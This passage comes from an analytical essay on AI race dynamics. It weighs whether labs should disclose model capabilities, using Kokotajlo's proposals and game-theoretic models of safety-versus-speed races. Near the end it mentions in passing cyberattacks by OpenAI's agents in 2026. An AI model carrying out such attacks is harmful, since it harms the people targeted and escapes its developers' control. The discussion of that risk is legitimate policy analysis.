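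Kokotajlo once believed that openness would cause a race, which somebody would win by neglecting safety. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals would be "racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless". He also thought the Chinese government would find out anyway, just as the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project while Congress remained uninformed. According to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, security experts at major AI companies told him, "Of course we're probably penetrated by the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] already".

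He proposed that once their systems passed certain test scores, companies should publish the best results of the models they used internally and let at least ten thousand outside researchers study those models under close monitoring. He did not want companies to give the models away. They should also publish a safety case, a document explaining why they believed they were not endangering the public, and let employees criticise it openly. He accepted that this would help some bad actors learn things sooner.

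A reader objected that Chinese spying would not tell American companies one another's secrets, but that detailed disclosures could show those companies which research to pursue and help them raise money. Another replied that people in the industry and their investors mostly knew what was happening already, but that the general public did not, and could dismiss reports of rapid progress as hype without a credible source.

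Kokotajlo's premise about rivals was not true of Google before ChatGPT but was more plausible by 2025, after two years of heavy investment. But even in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were able to delay training, so they had not been racing at all costs. Amodei's response to OpenAI's disclosure that summer is one encouraging example for his wider argument.

### When rivals know each other's capabilities

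*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study whether a race becomes more dangerous when competitors know how capable the others are. The competitors in the model represent two states, but AI companies may face similar incentives.

Each side has a capability *x* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows it down, so its performance in the race is

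*k* = *x* − *s*.

The winner deploys the technology. It works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for both sides. A side gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *η* if its rival wins safely. The number *η*, called enmity, measures how much a side minds losing.

Decisiveness, written here as *d*, is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning:

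chance that side 1 wins = e^(*dk*₁) / (e^(*dk*₁) + e^(*dk*₂)).

At *d* = 0 the race is pure luck. As *d* grows, even a tiny lead becomes enough to win almost every time.

For example, suppose both sides have the same capability, the rival is fully safe, and enmity is 0.9. If a side also chooses full safety, its expected payoff is 0.55, from an even chance of 1 or 0.1. If it cuts its safety to 0.9, it gains a lead of 0.1. At *d* = 1, this raises its chance of winning only to 52.5%, and its expected payoff falls to 0.52. At *d* = 6, its chance of winning rises to about 65% and its expected payoff to 0.62, so it does better by reducing safety.

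Emery-Xu and colleagues then compared races in which each side knows only its own capability with races in which both capabilities are public. In the first case, a weak side will assume that it is probably behind and take risks to catch up. In the second, the sides have little reason to cut safety if they are far apart, but may cut it drastically if they are close. In an extremely decisive race, the leader's safety level equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5, but a gap of 0.09 gives only 0.1, or a 90% chance of disaster.

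Public knowledge of capabilities prevents some dangerous races and causes others. In one worked example, it was safer than private knowledge when decisiveness was below 6 and riskier above that. An earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had made knowledge of rivals look more dangerous, partly because it assumed that the best-performing side always won. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including their own.

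They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The Americans could see that they were close behind, and launched their own within four months. But secrecy also caused trouble. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his long-range missiles without proving he had them, and the US Air Force greatly overestimated their number. By 1961 the United States had built 40 such missiles, while the Soviet Union had 4.

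It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate low decisiveness with the early, uncertain stages of research, and Alexander noted that rivals had matched OpenAI's models within months. The race could become much more decisive if AI automates AI research, because a small lead might then grow quickly. Kokotajlo was worried about this situation, so Emery-Xu and colleagues' model gives a reason to be wary of disclosure when he thinks the public needs it most. He would reply that rivals will know anyway, and that secrecy mainly keeps the public uninformed.

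Telling rivals about a model is also different from showing it to the public. The equations include no voters or regulators, so public alarm about ChatGPT would not change the competitors' choices. Emery-Xu and colleagues also fixed the number of competitors and the value of winning. ChatGPT changed both by showing that chatbots could attract millions of users and drawing new companies into the market. Releasing a popular product may therefore be unsafe even if public knowledge of capabilities is safe in a race with low decisiveness. A company could also inform one group without the other, for instance by letting government testers examine a model confidentially.

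In that model, each side chooses its safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that keep adjusting their speed in response to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and if AI gets ahead of it, the firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits. The firms cannot sustain a slower pace together when that risk is low, but they can when it is high enough, even if they hide their progress. At intermediate levels of risk, each firm may hold back because it expects the other to race if it speeds up.

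Secrecy weakens this threat because a firm can race before its rival notices. If the firm can hide its models for a period *L*, and safety research advances at a fraction *g* of the firm's top speed, racing secretly gives it a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). If *g* is one half and *L* is three to nine months, as Kokotajlo estimates, the lead is 1.5 to 4.5 months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay. Disclosure makes cooperation easier but doesn't guarantee it, since racing remains a possible outcome however short the delay is.

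Real people may not follow either model closely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' choices depended on their position in the race and on what their rivals had done. Their general willingness to take risks did not significantly predict unsafe choices once the researchers accounted for those factors, but a high risk to themselves made them more careful. The experiment suggests that telling a developer it has fallen behind could be dangerous, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a developer that knows it is far behind to have little reason to cut corners. However, a laboratory game is weak evidence about companies with billions of dollars at stake.

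### Why 2023 cannot settle the argument

Nobody can measure *m* or *n* from the events of 2023. Finding *m* requires knowing when another company would have launched a similar chatbot and whether the public would have reacted the same way. Finding *n* also requires agreement on what counts as dangerous AI. Its arrival can be dated if the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026 count, but not if the term means superintelligence.

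The alarm and the investment also had the same cause. A commenter on Critch's post asked whether the public could ever have become concerned without the hype and funding, since the hype was part of what worried people. The release of ChatGPT can't settle this question because it brought alarm and investment at once. The 2026 disclosures came closer to separating the two, but stronger models and the approaching American election could also explain why developers became more careful that year.

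The effects of disclosing test results may be easier to study than the effects of launching a product. If companies reported some dangerous test results immediately and others months later, researchers could compare how rivals and legislators responded. They can't make a similar comparison for ChatGPT's launch because it can't be repeated.
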